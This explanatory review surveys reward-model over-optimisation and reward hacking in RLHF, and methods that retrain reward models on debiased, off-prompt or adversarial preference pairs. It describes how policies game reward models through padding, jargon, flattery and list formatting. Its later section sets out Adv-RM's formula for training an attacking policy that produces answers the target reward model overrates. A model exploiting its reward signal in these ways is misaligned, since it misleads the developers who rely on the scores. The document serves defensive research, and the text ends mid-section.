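# Retraining reward models on debiased or adversarial preference data to limit over-optimisation: methods, costs, repeated rounds and limits

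## Background: how reward models are trained and why policies exploit them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human comparisons of answers, known as preference data, and use them to fit a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The reward model is needed because people cannot judge every answer produced during training. Finally, developers train the language model, which researchers call the policy, to write answers that score highly.

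A reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want. If the model overrates a kind of answer, training pushes the policy towards it, and after enough training the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. One defence is to retrain the reward model on newly gathered comparisons that expose the overrated answers.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the starting model writes both answers and a judge picks between them. The judge is a person or, in many experiments, a larger reward model that stands in for people.

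A pair records a choice and no scores, so something has to link the two. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If R(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(x, A) − R(x, B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function σ of the score gap. Equal scores give a predicted probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because the gaps stay the same.

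Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

−log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected))

A pair adds 0.31 to this loss before averaging if the reward model scores the preferred response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if the order is reversed. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the gap has size 1 − σ(gap), which is about 0.05 for a pair in the right order by three points and about 0.95 for a pair in the wrong order by three points. A comparison that contradicts the current scores therefore changes the reward model far more than one that confirms them, so a fairly small number of well-chosen pairs might be able to correct it.

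The same loss can give inaccurate scores where comparisons are scarce. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three possible answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Since the true gap is 1, the third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the loss keeps falling however far the third answer's score rises above the first's, and a policy that maximises the score chooses the third answer, whose true reward is 0. The other 1,000 comparisons do not help, because none of them involves the third answer.

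Plentiful data can also mislead a reward model if they are skewed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used preference collection. When only one of two answers used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for answers heavy in jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can lower its loss on such pairs by scoring lists highly regardless of their content.

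### What the policy optimises

With the reward model fixed, training changes the policy π to maximise

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer that the policy writes and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero while the two models agree. The coefficient β sets the price of moving, and Wolf and colleagues use 0.0001. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then samples answers, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

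The penalty does not depend on why an answer's probability changed. An answer that has become e² (about 7.4) times likelier than it was under the starting model receives a penalty of 2β, whether it is a real improvement or padding that happens to score well.

Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure without any training. The model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Researchers like the method partly because this formula lets them set the amount of optimisation exactly.

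The policy's answers drift from those in the preference pairs. Wolf and colleagues point out that the reward model then has to score text unlike anything in its training data, just when the policy depends on it most.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Over-optimisation is training a policy so far that its answers stop improving even though its reward-model score keeps rising. Detecting it requires a gold score, which is a measure of quality treated as the truth, such as human judgement or a much stronger reward model. Reward hacking is when a policy raises its reward in ways that leave its answers no better or make them worse, and the particular pattern it uses is called an exploit. This behaviour can begin before training reaches the stage of over-optimisation. For example, a policy that starts padding its answers early in training is already hacking, though its gold score may still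 be rising because other changes outweigh the padding.

Usage in the literature is looser than this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat over-optimisation of reward models as a special case of reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the two terms interchangeably, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list over-optimisation among several synonyms or near-synonyms for reward hacking.

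Definitions of reward hacking also differ in how severe the failure must be. A statistical review of RLHF, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), counts any case in which optimisation reaches high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a stricter definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the policy that scores best on the proxy reward to have lower true reward than the reference policy.

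In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which applies to reward functions rather than to any one policy. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values twice as much. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Retraining on a finite set of preference pairs is very unlikely to meet that standard, but it can aim to remove wrong rankings among the policies that training is likely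 to reach.

### How the gold score rises and falls

The measurements that shaped later work date from 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept a tenth for validation, and they fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

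- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a is the initial rate of gain from optimisation, and b is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

For best-of-n the peak takes one line of calculus. The slope a − 2b·d is zero at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.1 the gold score reaches 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and is at zero again by d = 10. Halving b would double both the peak and the distance at which it comes, so b is the number that someone retraining a reward model would most like to bring down. (These are round figures for the arithmetic. A d of 5 means 25 nats, and best-of-n would need some 200 billion samples per prompt to get there.)

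The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be right close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, although it works well within one method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data up to n = 60,000.

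Their explanation of the two constants matters for retraining. Random noise in the proxy wastes some of the optimisation by selecting answers that the proxy overrates by chance, but under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold score still rises with the proxy score. They attribute this loss to the a term. They attribute the eventual decline in gold score, and most of b, to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model would learn to reward length without limit, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Larger proxies had a smoothly smaller b. A KL penalty brought no such benefit in their runs. It acted like early stopping, with the same gold score at the same KL, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

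*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the finding that the gold score rises and then falls.

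Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they found that the peak gold score grows in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With noiseless labels, this relationship explained 97 to 99% of the variation. According to their theory, the KL budget should grow with log M, since a larger budget risks over-optimisation and a smaller one misses some of the possible improvement.

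The return from more comparisons grows slowly. A five-hundredfold increase, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. But the theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the answers' rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. The law therefore describes the gain from collecting more of the same kind of data, not the gain from comparisons aimed at the reward model's known errors.

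### Adding comparisons that correct the errors

If the errors come from gaps or biases in the comparisons, the natural remedy is to add comparisons that fill the gaps or offset the biases. The idea is older than RLHF for chatbots. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues observed that a learning system in effect has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which is usually static and cannot respond. They proposed "adversarial reward functions", in which the reward function is itself an agent that looks for scenarios the learning system rates as high in reward but a human labels as low. The checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense". They did not build such a system, but Bukharin, Qian and colleagues built a version for language models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). They remark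 that relying on human annotators, as the 2016 proposal suggested, would have been expensive and difficult.

Debiased pairs, one of two kinds of corrective data to come out of this, target a fault that has already been identified. Bharadwaj and colleagues name five faults (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), rewrite answers to exaggerate one of them, and add pairs in which the exaggerated answer is rejected. For example, out of 1,000 pairs in which only one answer has a list, about 655 favour the answer with the list and 345 favour the other. Adding 310 pairs in which the list loses would even the count, so the presence of a list would no longer predict the label. Whether an even split is the right target depends on how much people actually like lists.

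An adversarial pair targets a fault that nobody has identified beforehand. Its rejected answer comes from a search for poor answers that the current reward model scores highly. Bukharin and colleagues run the search by training a second policy to write answers that the target reward model rates well and another reward model rates badly. They found exploits that few people would have predicted, such as answers with no punctuation and answers with random text in the middle. The search needs some way to tell a bad answer with a high score from a good one. This check isn't needed for a debiased pair, because the person who designed the rewrite already knows what is wrong with it.

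Iterated RLHF, which collects fresh comparisons on whatever the latest policy writes, is a looser relative of both. A round of retraining in the stricter sense goes like this:

1. Look for answers that the current reward model overrates, either by exaggerating a named feature and watching the score or by running a search against the model.
2. Confirm that these answers are poor. Human judges can do this, or a stronger model; Bukharin and colleagues rely on unusually strong disagreement between two reward models.
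3. Pair each one, as the rejected answer, with a sound answer to the same prompt.
4. Add the pairs to the original comparisons and retrain. Bukharin and colleagues add around 1,000 pairs and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model in the same way, and train a policy on it to see how long the gold score holds up. Any exploit that still works supplies the pairs for another round.

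## Correcting a known bias with debiased preference pairs

Developers often know about a fault in a reward model before a policy has exploited it. To correct the fault, they identify the feature the model overrates, measure how strongly its scores depend on that feature, and build preference pairs in which the feature no longer correlates with being preferred. They then discard faulty pairs, mix the rest with ordinary comparisons and fine-tune the reward model. Researchers call the use of these rewritten pairs counterfactual data augmentation, because each pair shows how an answer would look with one feature changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied it to their five features, from length to vagueness, and gave the most detailed account of how the correction can succeed or overshoot.

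### Isolating one feature by rewriting twice

Scores on ordinary answers do not reliably show which features a reward model responds to. Long answers score well, for example, but they also tend to contain more information, so a correlation between length and score does not show that length itself raises the score. A cleaner test compares two answers that differ in little besides length.

Asking a language model to lengthen an answer comes close. However, the rewriting model tends to change other things on the way, such as the phrasing, and the score gap between the original and the rewrite then reflects those changes too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use a protocol called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which rewrites the answer a second time:

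1. GPT-4o writes an answer to the query.
2. GPT-4o rewrites that answer to amplify the feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the longer version to make it shorter again.
4. The reward model scores the outputs of steps 2 and 3.

The lengthened and re-shortened answers have both passed through the rewriting model, so comparing their scores cancels out most of the side effects of rewriting. Suppose the original answer scores 2.0, the lengthened one 3.2 and the re-shortened one 2.5 (invented figures). Comparing the lengthened answer with the original would put the effect of length at 1.2 points. Comparing it with the re-shortened answer gives a corrected estimate of 0.7, and the other 0.5 comes from the rewriting.

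They made 100 such pairs for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated queries such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness took expert knowledge, so the judges were three of the paper's authors.

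### Skew and miscalibration

Two measures summarise the results. Write A for the answer without the feature and A′ for the answer with it. The skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores A′ higher:

skew = (1/N) · number of pairs with R(x, A′) > R(x, A)

Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority favour different answers. A perfect reward model would have zero miscalibration, and its skew would equal the human skew, the rate at which people favour the answer with the feature. That skew would not be zero or 50%, because people sometimes want a longer answer or a list.

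Skew is based on how often a reward model favours answers with a given feature overall, while miscalibration is the share of pairs on which its choice differs from people's. Across four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the longer answer scored higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. Those two rates are consistent with miscalibration anywhere from 26% to 94%, depending on how much the pairs where the models favoured the longer answer overlap with those where people did. A reward model can match the human skew exactly and still disagree with people on many pairs. Similarly, the reward models favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with people's choices on 40.6% of pairs.

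Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. Structure had by far the highest skew, at 89.5%, but its miscalibration was low because people preferred the list version about as often as the reward models scored it higher. Ranking the features by skew alone would have made structure look like the worst fault, even though the reward models matched human preferences most closely on it.

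### Building a pair that breaks the link

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their training pairs from the Skywork collection, which the developers of all four reward models had used. They labelled whether each answer in a pair had the feature, using GPT-4o for structure, jargon and vagueness, and selected pairs in which neither answer had it. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to exaggerate the feature. In the new pair, the original chosen answer is still preferred, and the rewritten answer replaces the original rejected one.

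This construction needs no new human labels because the rejected answer was already the worse of the two, and the rewrite is supposed to add a fault to it. It is safe to assume that making an answer vaguer adds a fault, but much less safe to assume this about adding structure, since turning a passable answer into a clear list might make it the better one.

A worked example shows what such a pair adds to training. Suppose that, for a question about the benefits of exercise, the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.2. The original pair is in the right order by 0.8, so its Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.37. GPT-4o now pads the rejected answer with empty phrases and its score rises to 3.5. The poor answer leads by 1.5, and the loss is

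−log σ(2.0 − 3.5) = log(1 + e^1.5) = log 5.48 = 1.70

The gradient with respect to the gap has size 0.82 for the new pair, against 0.31 for the original pair. The new pair therefore has a strong effect on fine-tuning until the better answer scores higher. Once it scores higher by 1, the loss is log(1 + e^−1) = 0.31 and the gradient has dropped to 0.27.

The gap has moved by 2.5 points, but the loss does not determine whether the reward model scores padding lower or just this answer's content. Training on hundreds of pairs on different subjects, rather than a single pair, can separate the two because padding is the main thing the rejected answers have in common.

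Fine-tuning only on rewritten answers could also make the reward model worse at judging normal ones. For structure and jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues mixed 750 new pairs with 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, sampled to match how often the feature occurs in the training data. For the other three features, they used between 500 and 1,000 new pairs and no ordinary examples. They did not check the finished rewrites. They fine-tuned the existing reward models for three epochs using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed.

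### What the correction achieved

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the reward models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The changes differed between features. The table gives them in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for miscalibration.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval |
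|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The pairs lowered the skew for every feature, including structure and sycophancy, where it had not been too high. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the reward models already favoured lists at the human rate and flattery slightly below it, so lowering the skew moved them away from people's preferences. Measuring the human skew first would have shown that these two features did not need this kind of correction.

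Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance. With 100 test pairs per feature, the small gain for length and both rises could be noise. The human labels are also noisy, with agreement among the judges ranging from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness. The largest gain was for vagueness, the feature the authors themselves judged.

Correcting several biases together worked about as well as correcting them separately. Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled 500 preference pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, and fine-tuned the reward model once on the combined set. Jargon skew fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the 20.9% for humans. Length skew fell to 45.2%, still well above the 33.7% for humans. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank a better answer above a worse one, dropped by about 0.9%.

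These gains are narrow evidence of robustness. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured them on the same five biases they trained against, and GPT-4o wrote both the training and test rewrites from the same kind of instructions. A reward model might have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of padding an answer, and a policy could still find a different way. They also did not train a policy on the corrected reward models, so the experiment does not show whether a policy's gold score would take longer to fall.

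### Pairing answers with the wrong prompts

Correcting for named features one at a time leaves the unnamed ones in place. In *RRM* (robust reward model), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to remove a whole class of them at once. They target what they call context-free artifacts, which are properties of an answer that are visible without reading the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Ordinary pairs cannot always expose a reward model's reliance on these artifacts, because both answers are on topic and quality may correlate with the artifact.

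The remedy is to show the reward model answers under prompts they were not written for. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two answers and four answers borrowed from two other prompts. Simple rules then supply the labels:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins, even if it was the rejected answer in the original pair.
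- If neither belongs to the prompt, the label is a tie.

Six answers make 15 pairs, so each original pair yields 14 more, eight with a winner and six ties. Nobody has to rewrite or judge any answers to create these extra pairs.

The enlarged data weakens artifacts because chosen answers no longer win every comparison. In the original data, a chosen answer wins its only comparison. In the enlarged data, it wins five, one against its own rejected partner and four against borrowed answers. It also loses four, because it appears as an off-topic answer under two other prompts and loses to both answers there. A rejected answer wins four and loses five. If an opening phrase occurred only in chosen answers, answers with that phrase would now win five of their nine comparisons, only slightly better than chance, so a reward model would have to use the prompt to reach a low loss.

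Most of the new pairs are easy, since an off-topic answer is usually obvious. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the correct value, which is 0.5 for a tie. This increased their dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so they kept about a third of the pairs they checked.

They also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data, then trained both kinds of reward model on that data. Next, they added the same phrase to a random share of a language model's answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

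Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, they went on to train policies, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. The policy generated five answers to each prompt, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for the judge's bias towards long answers.

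| Reward model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best of 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| RRM, best of 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM, best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| RRM, DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

Increasing the number of answers in best-of-n sampling from 8 to 64 raises the KL divergence from 1.2 to 3.2 nats. In the best-of-n rows, the length-controlled win rate rose over that range by about 4 points with the ordinary reward model and by 15 with RRM, so the extra optimisation improved answers more with the debiased model. Neither win rate had peaked, so the figures cannot show how far RRM delays the eventual decline.

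The benefit for the DPO policies is 19 points after the length adjustment and only 2 before it. Much of the improvement therefore comes from doing about as well with shorter answers, which is what correcting a length bias should achieve. ODIN, a method that separates a length score from a quality score inside the reward model, reached 48.3% on the length-controlled measure and slightly outscored RRM on a second benchmark, MT-Bench (8.39 against 8.31).

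RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect mathematics and code less to begin with. The method is also unlikely to do much about sycophancy, because it only balances properties visible without the prompt. Whether an answer flatters the user depends on what the user wrote, so the same answer under another prompt is off topic rather than sycophantic.

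### Varying quality instead of style

Another way to avoid listing biases is to list what makes an answer good. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) ask a large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which attributes should determine the quality of an answer to each prompt. They call these attributes, such as accuracy, causal because changing one changes how good the answer is. They treat all other attributes as spurious.

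The language model then rewrites answers, changing one attribute at a time. For example, it can make the chosen answer less accurate, creating a pair in which the original is preferred, or make the rejected answer more accurate, creating a pair in which the rewrite is preferred. Since the two answers share most of their style, the reward model has to use the changed attribute to tell which is better.

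Style does not stay completely fixed. An answer that becomes more thorough usually becomes longer as well. Srivastava and colleagues deal with this by adding tie pairs, in which the same two answers appear under an unrelated prompt. For a score gap Δ, a tie pair contributes

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 0.95 when they differ by 1.5. The reward model thus learns not to score the longer, more thorough answer higher when its content is irrelevant. As in RRM, a filter keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong.

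In the 2025 preprint of the same work, Srivastava and colleagues explain that they did not create the ties by paraphrasing answers or changing their style directly because such a rewrite may also change the content, which would make the tie label false. They swapped the prompt instead, which leaves both answers unchanged. The objection to rewriting also applies to the debiased pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, though less strongly, since their label stays correct as long as the rewrite does not improve the rejected answer too much.

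On the type of reward model that gives each answer a single score, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5%, with RRM at 83.5%. The gap was wider where length misleads. On 761 RewardBench examples in which the correct answer was shorter by at least 100 tokens, the method reached 83%, RRM 68% and an ordinary reward model 64%. (For these tests and the policy runs, Srivastava and colleagues used a pairwise model, which reads both answers together and outputs a preference. Liu and colleagues used the same type throughout, so the policy results for both methods may not carry over fully to single-score reward models.)

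The preprint tested policies only through best-of-n sampling. When each reward model picked from 32 answers and GPT-4 judged the picks, the new reward model's pick won 45% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model's, lost 22% and tied the rest. The published version also tests policies trained with DPO. The new reward model's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 56.2% with RRM and 52.4% with an ordinary reward model.

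The lengths of these policies' answers are less encouraging. Answers from the policy trained with the new reward model had an average length of 3,445, hardly shorter than the 3,572 with the ordinary one. With RRM the average was 3,774, although RRM had cut length by more than a quarter in the runs of Liu and colleagues. The later comparison trained its reward models on UltraFeedback alone, one of the eight sources that Liu and colleagues had combined, so RRM's control over length evidently depends on the data it starts from. Good accuracy on examples where the shorter answer is right did not stop the policy from writing long answers, which is a reason to test a correction on a trained policy as well as on fixed pairs.

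The method depends on the language model's judgement of quality. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, the pairwise model's average RewardBench accuracy dropped from 87.8% to 85.2%, which was still above RRM. They also tried rewrites that varied five features that usually should not matter (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice), and accuracy fell markedly. Their baselines did not include Bharadwaj and colleagues' procedure, so there is no direct comparison between correcting named biases and varying quality.

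### Finding the bias before making the pairs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, keep the first method's targeted pairs but try to automate the choice of target. They train a language model, the explainer, to read a prompt and two answers and describe in plain words why one answer might have scored higher. Each description must name a single behaviour that an editor could add or remove.

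A plausible description may still be wrong, so He and colleagues test it on the reward model. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. In one of their examples, the question is why cattle can fly, and the behaviour is answering directly before giving context. Adding "No" to the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and removing the direct opening from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

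They first trained the explainer to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o, then trained it with DPO to favour descriptions that had passed both tests over those that had not. For one of the three reward models they studied, this second stage raised the share of descriptions passing both tests from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o itself. About half of the trained explainer's descriptions are still wrong, or at least unconfirmed, so the two-way test remains necessary.

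A behaviour that raises the score need not be a bias, as the direct answer about cattle shows. To find the biases, He and colleagues took 50 preference pairs for each reward model and kept a description only if it passed both tests and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 merged and filtered what remained. For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B this left six biases:

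- padding the answer with extra words,
- polished or prestigious wording,
- repeating the user's own details back to them,
- broadening the scope beyond the question,
- sounding more decisive than the content justifies,
- adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

Some of these are much more specific than "length" or "jargon". For example, the fifth includes changing "you can expect around 70% accuracy" to "you should expect".

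The discovery is only partly open-ended. The explainer's instruction lists unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as examples of shortcuts to look for. About a fifth of its training examples came from two datasets of known reward hacking, one of them built by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Several of the six biases closely match those hints. Quantified uncertainty and broadened scope are better evidence that the method can find biases its designers did not mention.

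The pairs are made as before, but with a stricter filter. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to include the bias. In a separate call, it compares the chosen answer and the rewrite in random order, judging which is better in substance and whether the bias is present. A pair is kept only if the chosen answer is better and free of the bias and the rewrite shows it. For RM-Mistral-7B, 500 candidates for each of six biases yielded 775 usable pairs, about a quarter of the total. The filter guards against mislabelled pairs that the unchecked procedure could let through. However, it also rejects pairs where the bias fools GPT-4o, and the reward model may need those pairs most.

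He and colleagues mixed the remaining pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones and fine-tuned a reward model on the mixture. They also fine-tuned a control on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of answers designed to fool reward models.

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With debiased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
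| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

In the control, ordinary pairs alone accounted for 60 to 70% of each improvement, and the debiased pairs added 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points for the three models. On a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, the debiased pairs added more for the first two models (5.3 and 4.4 points) and again little for the third. In the style category of RewardHackBench, they added nothing over ordinary pairs for any of the models, although several of the discovered biases concern style. Bharadwaj and colleagues had no such control, so part of their improvement may also have come from further training.

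General accuracy changed little. On JudgeBench, a test of ordinary judging ability, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for the first reward model and fell by 1.3 and 0.4 points for the other two. He and colleagues did not train a policy using any of the corrected reward models.

### What each method needs to know in advance

The methods differ mainly in the knowledge that someone has to supply before training.

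| Method | Needed in advance | Main blind spot | Policy results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named biases (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | The bias, a way to detect it and the rate at which people like the feature | Any bias not on the list | None |
| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | Only the original pairs | Biases that depend on the prompt | DPO and best-of-n |
| Causal rubrics (Srivastava and colleagues) | A language model that can list what makes an answer good | Qualities that the language model misjudges | DPO and best-of-n |
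| Discovered biases (He and colleagues) | Human-labelled pairs and a trained explainer | Biases that the sampled pairs do not reveal | None |

RRM is the natural starting point when developers suspect superficial biases but cannot say which, since it requires no rewriting and has improved trained policies. Named-bias pairs suit traits that developers have found the reward model favours more than people do, as with jargon and vagueness. Pairs that always reject the flattering answer are unsuitable for correcting flattery, because the reward models favoured flattering answers at about the right rate overall but often made the wrong individual choices. Pairs that vary accuracy or relevance fit that problem better in principle, though Srivastava and colleagues did not report a separate test on sycophancy.

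Three of the methods also rely on a large language model to rewrite answers, and two of those use it to decide what counts as quality or whether a rewrite is still the worse answer. These models have biases too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models favoured the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people favoured it in about half.

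## Finding unknown faults by search and training on adversarial pairs

The explainer that He and colleagues trained can find only biases that appear in the sampled preference pairs. Many exploits never appear there, because ordinary models rarely write the answers that would reveal them. A search can produce those answers by generating text aimed at the reward model and keeping what the model overrates.

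Searching for answers that the reward model scores highly also finds answers that are actually good. These methods therefore differ mainly in how they identify the bad ones without human labels.

### Training a policy to attack the reward model

In Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues train an adversarial policy to exploit disagreement between the target reward model, R₁, and a second one, R₂. They normalise both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the two are comparable. The adversarial policy's reward for answer y to prompt x is

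- R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) is above a threshold T(x),
- R₁(x, y) minus a large constant otherwise.

The threshold is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting model's answers to that prompt. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12, depending on the run. The constant was 25 and is meant to make answers below the threshold worth less than answers above it.

Three invented answers show why the formula needs both the threshold and a large λ. Here λ is 10 and the threshold is 0.

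| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | Adversarial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models score it above average | 4.0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both models score it below average | −1.0 | −3.0 | −26 |
| Only the target scores it above average | 1.0 | −2.0 | 21 |

The third answer, the one worth finding, gets the highest reward. Without the threshold, the second answer would get a reward of 29, and the policy would learn to write text that both models already score badly. With equal weights (λ = 1), the first answer would get 3.5 and the third only 3.0, so the policy would favour a decent answer that the target merely overrates. When Bukharin and colleagues tested both changes, their attacks succeeded 93% of the time with the full method, 16% with equal weights and never without the threshold.

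The adversarial policy starts as an ordinary chat model with 8 billion parameters. It is trained with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. The answers the policy writes throughout training are collected, and most of the unsuitable ones are then discarded.

### Turning attacks into preference pairs

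An answer is kept only if its R₁ score is above the threshold and its weighted disagreement, R₁ − λ·R₂, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's answers. If disagreement follows a normal distribution, only about 2.5% of the starting model's answers would pass the disagreement test. Dropping this filter lowered the success rate from 93% to 73%.

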